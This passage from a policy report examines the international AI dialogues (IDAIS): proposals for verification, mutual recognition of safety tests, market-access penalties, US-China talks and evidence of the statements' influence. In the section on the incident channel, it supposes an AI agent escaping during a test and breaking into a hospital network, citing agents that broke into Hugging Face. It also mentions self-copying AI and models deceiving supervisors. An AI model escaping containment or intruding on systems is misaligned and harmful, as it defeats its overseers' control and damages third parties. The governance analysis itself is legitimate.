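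Governments pay for related work. NIST is collaborating with OpenMined on privacy-preserving evaluation to inform voluntary standards. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a joint programme between its technology ministry, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre as support for protecting models and data from theft and tampering. Treaty inspectors would need similarly secure hardware, but neither programme is a fund for checks between states. Amodo, which would benefit from such a fund, reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

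No Chinese developer or institute is among the named participants in the pilots by OpenMined, Amodo or Lucid, and that absence may matter more than the shortage of money. The Venice signatories wanted international teams to build the methods and try to break them, because a government is unlikely to trust a device that only its rival has examined. Dong also wants verification to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", and expects the parties to keep arguing about where to place red lines and who supplies the test data. Dong does not name a Chinese prototype or a budget for one.

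## An international body, mutual recognition and market access

Jointly designed checks are of little use until governments agree on what to check, how to compare the results and what to do about a state that fails. At Oxford, the IDAIS signatories asked for an "international coordination process", according to CHAI. They made more specific proposals at the next three dialogues.

Participants in the Beijing dialogue asked for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers. Under their proposal, a country would lose access to world markets if an international audit found its AI rules inadequate.

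Participants in the Venice dialogue proposed a body that would bring national AI safety authorities together. In the text published by IDAIS, this body would first ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration and tripwires (results or events that trigger an agreed response). Over time it could also set standards for verification methods. The earlier Beijing proposal to audit national rules appears only as "collaboration in the development and auditing of AI safety regulations", which sounds more like regulators reviewing each other's work than an outside inspection.

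Participants in the Shanghai dialogue asked for a body to coordinate standards and verification in support of global red lines. The summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* mentions no penalties. The London statement, which Tsinghua University reproduces, calls for arrangements between the leading AI jurisdictions to share information about cyber threats, and says cooperation with organisations such as Interpol would be welcome. It does not propose a new body.

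These proposals involve coordination, recognition and enforcement. Coordination is the least demanding for governments, since regulators only have to agree on terms and warn each other about incidents. Recognition requires trust, because a state accepts another's assessment of a model instead of making its own. Enforcement means penalizing a state that breaks the rules, and governments seldom give anyone that power over them. Several existing bodies coordinate, but none appears to offer recognition or enforcement of the kind the signatories wanted.

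### Recognising another country's tests

The Venice signatories asked states to work towards "mutual recognition and commensurability" of their safety assurance frameworks. Recognition depends on commensurability, which means that results can be compared. GPT-5.5 did better when AISI lifted a limit on tokens, so two institutes that set different limits could reach different verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake.

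Recognition also lets developers shop around. Suppose ten countries recognise each other's assessments, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a given dangerous model. If their errors are independent and the developer may apply to all ten, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A treaty could prevent this by making the first failure binding on everyone, which would bring the risk back to 5 per cent. Members would then have to report failures to each other, including those a developer would prefer to keep private.

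Recognizing other countries' evaluations may be the only feasible option for a small country, because few governments could build tests as demanding as AISI's for every danger on the Beijing list.

### How a market-access penalty would work

The Beijing audit would check a country's rules, not its products, against a global standard. IDAIS does not specify whether other states would bar only AI products from a country that failed the audit, or its other goods too.

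Aviation has a similar arrangement. The American regulator rates other countries' aviation authorities against international standards, and if an authority fails, airlines from that country cannot add new services to the United States. The restriction applies even to careful airlines, which gives them a reason to lobby their own government for better supervision. A Chinese or American AI developer with customers abroad would have the same incentive under the Beijing scheme.

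Whether the threat works depends on how many buyers join. Let *R* be a country's annual income from selling AI abroad, *s* the share of it that comes from participating states, and *q* the chance that an audit finds the country's rules inadequate. The expected annual loss from lax rules is *qsR*. Suppose, for illustration, that *R* is $20 billion, *s* is 60 per cent and *q* is 50 per cent. The expected loss is then $6 billion a year, so a country that gains $5 billion a year from lax rules would do better to tighten them. If a few large buyers leave the scheme and *s* falls to 40 per cent, the expected loss falls to $4 billion, and the country would do better to keep its rules lax.

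Buyer states have good reason to leave an agreement to close their markets, because a state that closes its market gives up useful models, possibly the best available, while neighbours that keep buying them benefit. It may also face retaliation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures against new American chip controls in November 2026, shortly before its suspension of a ban on exporting critical minerals to the United States was due to expire. A government with that kind of leverage could do serious economic harm to a state that closed its market.

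The Beijing signatories thought the penalty would effectively prevent the "development and deployment" of systems that breach the red lines. This seems too optimistic. Closing a market doesn't stop a company from using a model only internally, or a military from keeping one for itself. It also doesn't stop people abroad from downloading open weights, which are free and don't pass through customs.

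The United States and China, whose participation matters most, would also have trouble passing. The United States has no federal law that requires tests for the red lines, and China's pre-release assessment mainly concerns the content a model generates. Both would therefore be agreeing to a penalty that could apply to them first. The European Union would come closest to passing.

The signatories softened the proposal within six months. In Noema's copy of the Venice statement, conditions on market access are one example of the "incentives and penalty mechanisms" that states "can" use. No government appears to have adopted even this version. The EU can keep an unsafe model off its own market, but its decision depends on the model and its provider, not on the laws of the country the model comes from.

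### The institutes' network

The body closest to the Venice proposal is a network of national AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco on 20–21 November 2024. EOC's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists the network's founders as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In late 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

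Members have run three joint testing exercises. For the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They looked at its academic knowledge, its skill in several languages and its tendency to invent facts not in a supplied text.

Singapore's institute led the second exercise in early 2025. The participants tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They found that the strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that automated graders were sometimes less reliable than human ones. This matters for mutual recognition because a Telugu-speaking country cannot assume that a model that passed in English will behave the same way in Telugu.

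The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so the exercise provides little evidence of how dangerous the agents were. The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises do not include the United States.

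These exercises count as *applied* joint testing, but they weren't designed to decide whether a model should be released. The network can't require a developer to hand over a model, or require a member to act on a result.

Its members have not settled all the questions of method either. AISI reports that their discussions in San Diego showed growing agreement on the core principles of evaluation. They also agree that testers should examine whole AI systems as well as models, but they have not yet agreed how. The dispute over GPT-6.2 Astra was about this difference between testing models and testing systems. Two countries could not easily recognise each other's results if one tested models and the other tested systems.

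### China's proposals

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference issued in July 2025, calls for much the same thing on mutual recognition as the Venice statement. But the plan is only a document, with no members or staff, and no tests have been carried out under it.

China also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the same conference but gave few details at first, according to Concordia AI. Governments signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. This gives China an institution with member states, which the Action Plan lacked. There is no public sign yet that the organisation can inspect a developer, recognise a national test or penalise a state, or that it has tested a model.

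Chinese officials generally describe such institutions in broad terms. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements, including support for an international AI institution within the UN framework. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible". A year later, the chair of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) issued a statement calling for risk warnings, emergency response systems, tiered management of AI and permanent human control. Tiered management could include early-warning thresholds like those in the Venice statement, but the chair asked countries only to "explore" it.

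*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) discusses the 2026 meetings in Geneva and Shanghai. That divide makes it hard to imagine the United States joining a Chinese-led organisation. If China stays out of the institutes' network and the United States stays out of the new organisation, each body could develop standards that the other side ignores.

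### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's risks and benefits in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states, met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. Neither body has a laboratory for testing models or the power to compel a government or developer to do anything.

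A country without frontier developers can most easily raise the matter at the UN. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica proposed building a "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 dialogue. It would start with shared terms, comparable risk classes, compatible incident reports and evaluation methods in several languages, then move towards mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates. This order is more practical than what the Venice statement offers, because recognition comes after the steps that make results comparable. The proposal counts as *stated*.

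| Body or text | Members | Powers | Has it tested a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Ten founding members, without China | Shares methods and coordinates tests; can't bind anyone | Yes, in three joint exercises |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | None, as it is a text | None | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that join its founding agreement | Cooperation; no known power to inspect or penalise | Not as far as is publicly known |
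| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Writes reports | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN member states | Discussion | No |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Exchange of views and an incident channel | Not as far as is publicly known |

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Xiao complained in early September 2026 that the two governments had not resumed their talks on AI, shortly before they did so. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the first dialogue took place that month, during a round of trade consultations in the United States. The setting suggests that trade officials ran the session, though technical experts may have attended.

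The leaders then agreed to continue during Xi's state visit later that month. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes a dialogue to "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described much the same arrangement but called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua's announcement mentions neither evaluation nor verification.

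*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech in New York on 10 November in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest either government has come to the IDAIS proposals in these talks. But an exchange of best practices would not give either side the other's test results, let alone access to its models, and Bessent did not mention verifying the other side's claims in the reported remarks. This report classes the exchange as *stated* and the incident channel, which both governments agreed to set up, as *promised*.

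Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, within the deadline. Bessent had said that the summit would move the dialogue forward, but a meeting of two presidents does not replace a working session on test methods, and it is unclear whether officials also held the November round of the dialogue.

The summit's public results were on other subjects. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not explain how either country would check that the other complies. This would be very hard, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within a second looks much the same on paper as one who considers each one.

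Trump announced that the United States and China would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that nobody has said what these would contain or when negotiations would start. The announcement is still a change of position for Trump, who in September was reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken American leadership. Xi asked the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, in remarks reported by Xinhua and carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

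The incident channel could be useful even without guardrails. Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital network, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might mistake this for a state attack. Washington could use the channel to explain what happened and how to stop the agent. But a state that really had attacked the hospital would give the same explanation, so the Chinese government would have reason to doubt it. Even this modest measure would therefore be far more valuable with verification, such as logs that China could check for itself.

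### Has China tested a model together with a Western country?

No Chinese institution appears to have published a joint model test with a Western institution. Two Western institutes, AISI and CAISI, assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, without a Chinese partner. The network's second exercise included prompts in Mandarin and Cantonese, but no institute from mainland China took part.

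Singapore is the most likely intermediary, since it belongs to the network and has good relations with both powers. Its institute has also tested Google's model in an enclave without seeing the weights. But so far its main contribution to work between China and the West has been an agreed list of research topics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers audit techniques, secure infrastructure for evaluations, the measurement of AI risk, and tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Scientists from both sides contributed to it, but they did not run any of these tests together as part of that work.

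An open-weight model would be the obvious place to start. The Chinese and British institutes could each download the same version of DeepSeek V4-Pro, run the same published questions and compare scores. Neither would have to share anything secret. If the scores differed, the institutes would learn how far apart their methods are, which they need to know before either can recognise the other's results. They would have to choose the questions carefully, because a shared set of tasks on pathogens or cyberattacks could itself do harm. They could perhaps begin by testing whether the model deceives its supervisors.

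### Objections in the two capitals

The US government's main worry is that the United States would lose its lead under shared rules. Bessent argues that this lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. The strictest checks would also apply first to the first country to reach a threshold, usually the United States.

The Venice signatories replied that states should treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from competition over capabilities. The two can't always be separated, since delaying a release affects both. A better reply is that equal delays leave the gap between competitors unchanged. If the leader is five months ahead and every model above a threshold waits one month for tests, both release a month later and the follower is still five months behind. This holds only if the follower actually waits, so the reply depends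 on how well others can check that it does.

IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and "prepare verification measures". In the same list, it recommends that the government track chip sales and protect model weights from theft, so it evidently considers preparing verification methods compatible with staying ahead.

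Beijing has reason to suspect that Washington will use "safety" to preserve the American lead. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Beijing already faces export controls and will probably see a market-access penalty as another one.

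The signatories could answer that international auditors would judge American rules by the same standard, and might well fail them. That would protect China only if it had a real say in setting the standard and choosing the auditors. The institutes' network cannot currently offer this because China is not a member.

Both governments also fear that inspectors would take secrets home. Dong replies that scientists can design checks that keep those secrets hidden, but the enclave trials so far have not involved rival governments or the most powerful models. For now, a cautious official in either government could reasonably agree to share test methods but not access.

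Countries other than the United States and China have a different complaint, that they may have no part in writing the rules. Trump described the United States and China as the only leading players in AI. The Beijing statement promised inclusive institutions and broad access to the benefits, yet a poor country with no AI regulator and no frontier developer would also fail its audit. Negotiators could avoid this by auditing only states where companies train models above the registration threshold. Costa Rica's request that every country have the capacity to help define the rules is harder to meet, because someone would have to provide money and trained evaluators.

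## Whether the statements influenced what was adopted

Several governments and companies now do things that the IDAIS signatories asked for, but they may have got the ideas elsewhere. Showing influence would require more specific evidence: an official text that cites a statement, a drafter's account of where an idea came from, a demand so unusual that it probably had no other source, or dates that rule out earlier sources.

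When a government adopts an unusual demand, that is much better evidence of IDAIS's influence than when it adopts a common one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a government has a 90 per cent chance of requiring safety tests if IDAIS influenced it, and an 80 per cent chance if not. Someone who initially put the chance of influence at 50 per cent should, on seeing the law, raise that estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. If the government instead devotes a third of its AI research budget to safety, and the chances of that are 5 per cent with influence and 0.5 per cent without, the estimate should rise from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

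### Ideas that came before the dialogues

The safety frameworks under which companies test their models and tighten safeguards at set levels of capability influenced the dialogues' proposals rather than resulting from them. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a month before the Oxford meeting, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, three months before the Beijing meeting. The Venice signatories wrote that their approach builds on the "existing patchwork of voluntary commitments such as responsible scaling policies", according to IDAIS.

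Registration also has an earlier source, a July 2023 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment in which Gillian Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models. Hadfield later signed the first four IDAIS statements, and Cuéllar signed the one from Venice. American legislators could have taken the idea from the commentary without hearing of IDAIS.

Even the headline phrase from Venice, which describes AI safety as a "global public good", was already in use in China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, another signatory, led the drafting of a July 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that used the same idea. A year later, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), in an official English text from the Chinese Consulate General in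 Düsseldorf, called AI itself an "international public good". The phrases are similar but support different policies, since a government that regards AI as a public good will want to spread it.

China's standards committee TC260 released its first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, one day after the Venice meeting ended, which is too soon for the Venice statement to have been its source. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), published by a European standards project in China, says the framework was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic programme from October 2023. In February 2024, before the scientists met in Beijing, TC260 had already warned about AI that copies itself. The framework's warnings about self-copying therefore need not have come from the Beijing red lines, although those were six months old by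 September and could have influenced them.

The dialogues may still have spread ideas they did not invent. At the AI Seoul Summit, Concordia AI cited the Beijing red lines and asked for an international testing network and for responses triggered by certain risk thresholds. Governments agreed at the summit to work on thresholds, but diplomats usually negotiate such agreements before the speeches begin, so the citation may not have influenced this one.

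### What the signatories' employers did

Among the companies, Zhipu AI is the best case for influence. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed in Beijing two months before the company joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement that September. Zhang signed early enough that the dialogues could have influenced the company's decision, but the other fifteen companies also joined in Seoul, and neither of the first two IDAIS statements listed a signatory from any of them.

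An employee's signature is a poor guide to what a company will do. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed the same statement as Zhang, but ByteDance had not joined the commitments by the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. According to Singer and colleagues, the Chinese companies that had joined by then were Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax.

Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but Anthropic already had its own policy by then. In 2026 it dropped its promise to pause, moving away from what the signatories wanted. Zhu Yibo of StepFun signed only in July 2025, so that signing could not have influenced anything StepFun did earlier.

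The same problem arises with CAICT, which leads the Chinese industry commitments. Two of its staff, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, signed in Shanghai, seven months after the commitments first appeared. CAICT and its partners released a revised version on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, and added points on international cooperation and frontier risks, as IT之家 reported. Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio attended the event. The revision seems to be better evidence of influence than the original commitments, but an industry alliance would hardly rewrite its commitments in a day. If IDAIS shaped the additions, it probably did so through an earlier statement or private conversations.

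In Singapore, the overlap of people is much greater. Kwok-Yan Lam of the country's AI safety institute signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and Ong Chen Hui of the media and technology regulator signed the Venice one. In April 2025 Singapore hosted the meeting that led to *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). Six of the eight members of its planning committee had signed an IDAIS statement, including three of the four founders of the dialogues. Two of the five writing coordinators came from Ong's agency. Singapore may well have learned from IDAIS that such a group could agree on a text, but the group agreed on research topics, which do not require developers to do anything.

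Sebastian Hallensleben signed the Venice statement as chair of the committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act. The committee mainly writes standards for high-risk uses such as hiring software, on subjects the European Commission set in 2023, so it had little room to adopt the Venice proposals for frontier models. Bengio had a better opportunity, as chair of one of the expert groups that drafted the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code's provisions on outside evaluators resemble the Venice audits, and it is plausible that Bengio argued for them. But many other experts and organisations took part in the drafting, and some also wanted outside evaluation.

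The effect of the dialogues is hard to separate from that of their participants, because the organisers invited people who already had influence. Xi Jinping has publicly praised Yao's scientific work in a letter, and Xue advises China's State Council. Both could take an idea to the Chinese leadership without IDAIS. They also have other ways to reach the public. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, contains similar warnings, and Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin are among its co-authors.

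### The briefings in Beijing and Shanghai

On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. After the Shanghai dialogue, the scientists also presented their statement to senior officials and executives, but IDAIS does not describe the reaction.

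Both accounts come from the organisers, who have an interest in showing that officials listened, and neither names an official or a ministry. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify 'red lines' to prevent AI existential risks* took the officials' attendance in Beijing as a sign of tacit support. That may be right, but officials also go to meetings to find out what foreigners think. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed in Beijing, found "remarkable agreement" at the forum. His remark is good evidence about the participants but weak evidence about the Chinese government.

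In their account of the briefing, the organisers name only one executive, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. Eleven months after the briefing, 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments. The briefing could have contributed to that decision, but MiniMax joined at the same summit, and the organisers do not mention MiniMax in their account.

Later policy might show whether the briefings influenced the government. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system. Singer and colleagues call this the party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then. However, the official explanation cited risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, which the red lines don't cover.

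Xi's more recent language is closer to that of the scientists. In a 2026 speech quoted by MIRI, Xi warned of the need to "forestall loss of control" and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The Venice signatories had asked for early-warning thresholds and emergency preparedness. But Chinese officials have long used these terms for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents, and the country's 2007 emergency law has a chapter on monitoring and early warning. The concern about loss of control is better evidence of the scientists' influence, though Xi could have heard it from many people by 2026.

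### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The best evidence of influence concerns the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025. It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, to represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year.

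Fu Ying says the government supported the association's creation, but it is unclear which part of the government. Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Their guess gained some support in July 2025, when the head of one of the commission's centres spoke at the association's session in Shanghai.

Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as notable figures in building the association. Each of the four has signed at least three IDAIS statements. But they give most of the credit to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the British and American institutes announced there, and treat IDAIS as one influence among several. The Carnegie Endowment published this account while Cuéllar, who had signed in Venice, was its president, so it had no obvious reason to play the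 dialogues down.

Ten jurisdictions had set up safety institutes by the time of the launch, and China would probably have wanted a counterpart even if its scientists had not signed the statements. The dialogues may better explain why the association is concerned with catastrophic risk. When France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, neither country discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. The wording of the Chinese launch document, which Singer and colleagues reprint, suggests that IDAIS influenced it.

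| Subject | IDAIS statements | CnAISDA's launch document |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Achievable "despite geopolitical tensions" (Venice) | States are willing "despite geopolitical tensions" |
| Safety institutes | Created "to advance testing, research and standards-setting" (Venice) | Created "to accelerate evaluation, research, and standard setting" |
| Red lines | "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines", then early-warning thresholds (Venice) | "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines", then "early warning thresholds" |
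| Dangerous models | Levers to stem their "distribution and operation" (Beijing) | Ability to curb their "proliferation and operation" |

The Chinese versions are even closer. The official translation of the Venice statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品",全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), describes the institutes' work as 推进测评、研究和标准制定工作. The launch document uses the same thirteen characters in the same order. The Venice wording is a better match for this phrase than the British institute's functions, because the British list had information exchange where the Chinese one has standards. Singer and colleagues compare the phrase with the British functions.

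Whoever drafted the launch document almost certainly had the Venice statement at hand. They also borrowed from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which begins with nearly the same sentence and contains the same passage about terrorists, extremists and organised crime.

Xue's institute at Tsinghua co-hosted the launch with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, so the signatories were probably reusing their own words. This influence is modest, but it is the kind the organisers hope for, where scientists agree on a text abroad and take it into an institution at home.

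The association stated support for red lines and early warning, but adopted none of the demands that would require much of a developer. It wants the world to be able to stop dangerous models, yet does not ask for the registers that the Beijing signatories proposed for that purpose. It also leaves out safety cases, independent audits and verification between states. The Chinese version mentions early warning about dangerous systems but not thresholds.

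### Following the unusual demands

Three of the IDAIS demands are unusual enough to be recognizable if someone adopts them: spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, making market access depend on an international audit, and creating global funds for verification research.

The one-third demand dates from Oxford. According to CHAI, the signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. They repeated the figure for both developers and governments in Beijing. In the official Venice statement, they ask only for funds that grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending. Noema printed a version with a target of "a third of AI research and development". Other passages also differ, so the magazine may have used an earlier draft,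 and the signatories may have removed the number afterwards.

The later texts that signatories contributed to are no more specific. The Chinese association encourages countries to invest more in safety, and the London signatories asked for "sustained investment". Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a second meeting that May, aims to help investment in safety research keep pace with capabilities, but that aim doesn't specify how much to spend.

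OpenAI had already made a comparable promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. The pledge was also for a fixed amount of computing power, so its share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more. If the total grew tenfold, the original 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent.

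An outsider would need to know what a developer spends on safety research to test whether it meets the one-third target, and company accounts do not normally show that spending separately. The developer would also have to decide which work counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could get much closer to a third by relabelling work it already planned.

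A third of even $100 billion a year would be roughly 500 times the founding budget of Britain's publicly funded institute.

Even if a government adopted the one-third target, IDAIS would not be the only possible source. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the same demand in their Science article, whose first version appeared in October 2023, days before the Oxford statement. The market-access proposal also resembles an earlier plan, co-written in August 2023 by Robert Trager, who later signed the Beijing statement. Under that plan, an international body would certify countries' AI rules, and other states would close their markets to products from countries that failed.

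No one appears to have adopted the market-access proposal or the verification funds. Governments and companies did adopt other proposals, such as testing and capability thresholds, but many others outside the dialogues were also asking for those. One would expect this pattern if the dialogues had little influence, but also if governments listened carefully and then chose the proposals that were easiest to adopt.

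### Can agreement among scientists prepare agreement among states?

Sceptics can object that the dialogues bring together people who already agree and who have no mandate to negotiate. Scientists who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophic risk are more worried about it than most of their colleagues, so their agreement is not surprising. The first four lists of signatories also include nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has met Xi and Premier Li Qiang in person, which gives him more access to them than signing a joint statement would.

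Another criticism is that the wording is vague. Futurism found the Venice statement clear about what governments should do but "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might arise, though it thought the recommendations were probably good. Vague wording makes a statement easier to sign, but it also makes influence harder to detect, because almost any policy on AI incidents can be described as "emergency preparedness".

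Governments may also use the scientists for their own purposes. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese leadership backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a place in international discussions, and that people who worry about catastrophic AI risks remain a minority in Chinese policy debates. A foreign government that mistook the signatories' views for Beijing's could badly misjudge what China would accept in a negotiation.

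The organisers base their case on the Cold War. About thirty scientists met at the first Pugwash conference in 1957. Noema credits the conferences with influence on several arms-control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty six years later and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fifteen years later. In this view, scientists work out what the two sides could agree on and how they could check it, then explain this to their own governments, so that negotiators have something to start from when the politics change.

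This argument is reasonable and answers the objection about mandates. Because the scientists cannot commit their governments, they can discuss ideas that no diplomat could raise without seeming to make an offer. But the comparison with Pugwash has two weaknesses. Pugwash is remembered because treaties followed, while dialogues that led nowhere are mostly forgotten. Noema also writes of the weight that "disinterested" scientists carry, but some IDAIS signatories run AI companies, and the word fits them less well.

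The dialogues might also have influence through the working relationships they create. In November 2025 a World Internet Conference programme led by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge published a report on a global framework for AI safety, according to China Daily (2025). Both have signed IDAIS statements, but they had already written a paper together on cross-cultural cooperation in AI governance in 2020, three years before the first dialogue.

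Historians could trace some of Pugwash's influence only after participants published memoirs and Soviet archives opened. IDAIS is three years old, and the officials who attended its briefings may not describe them publicly for decades, if ever. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that the briefings had no effect.
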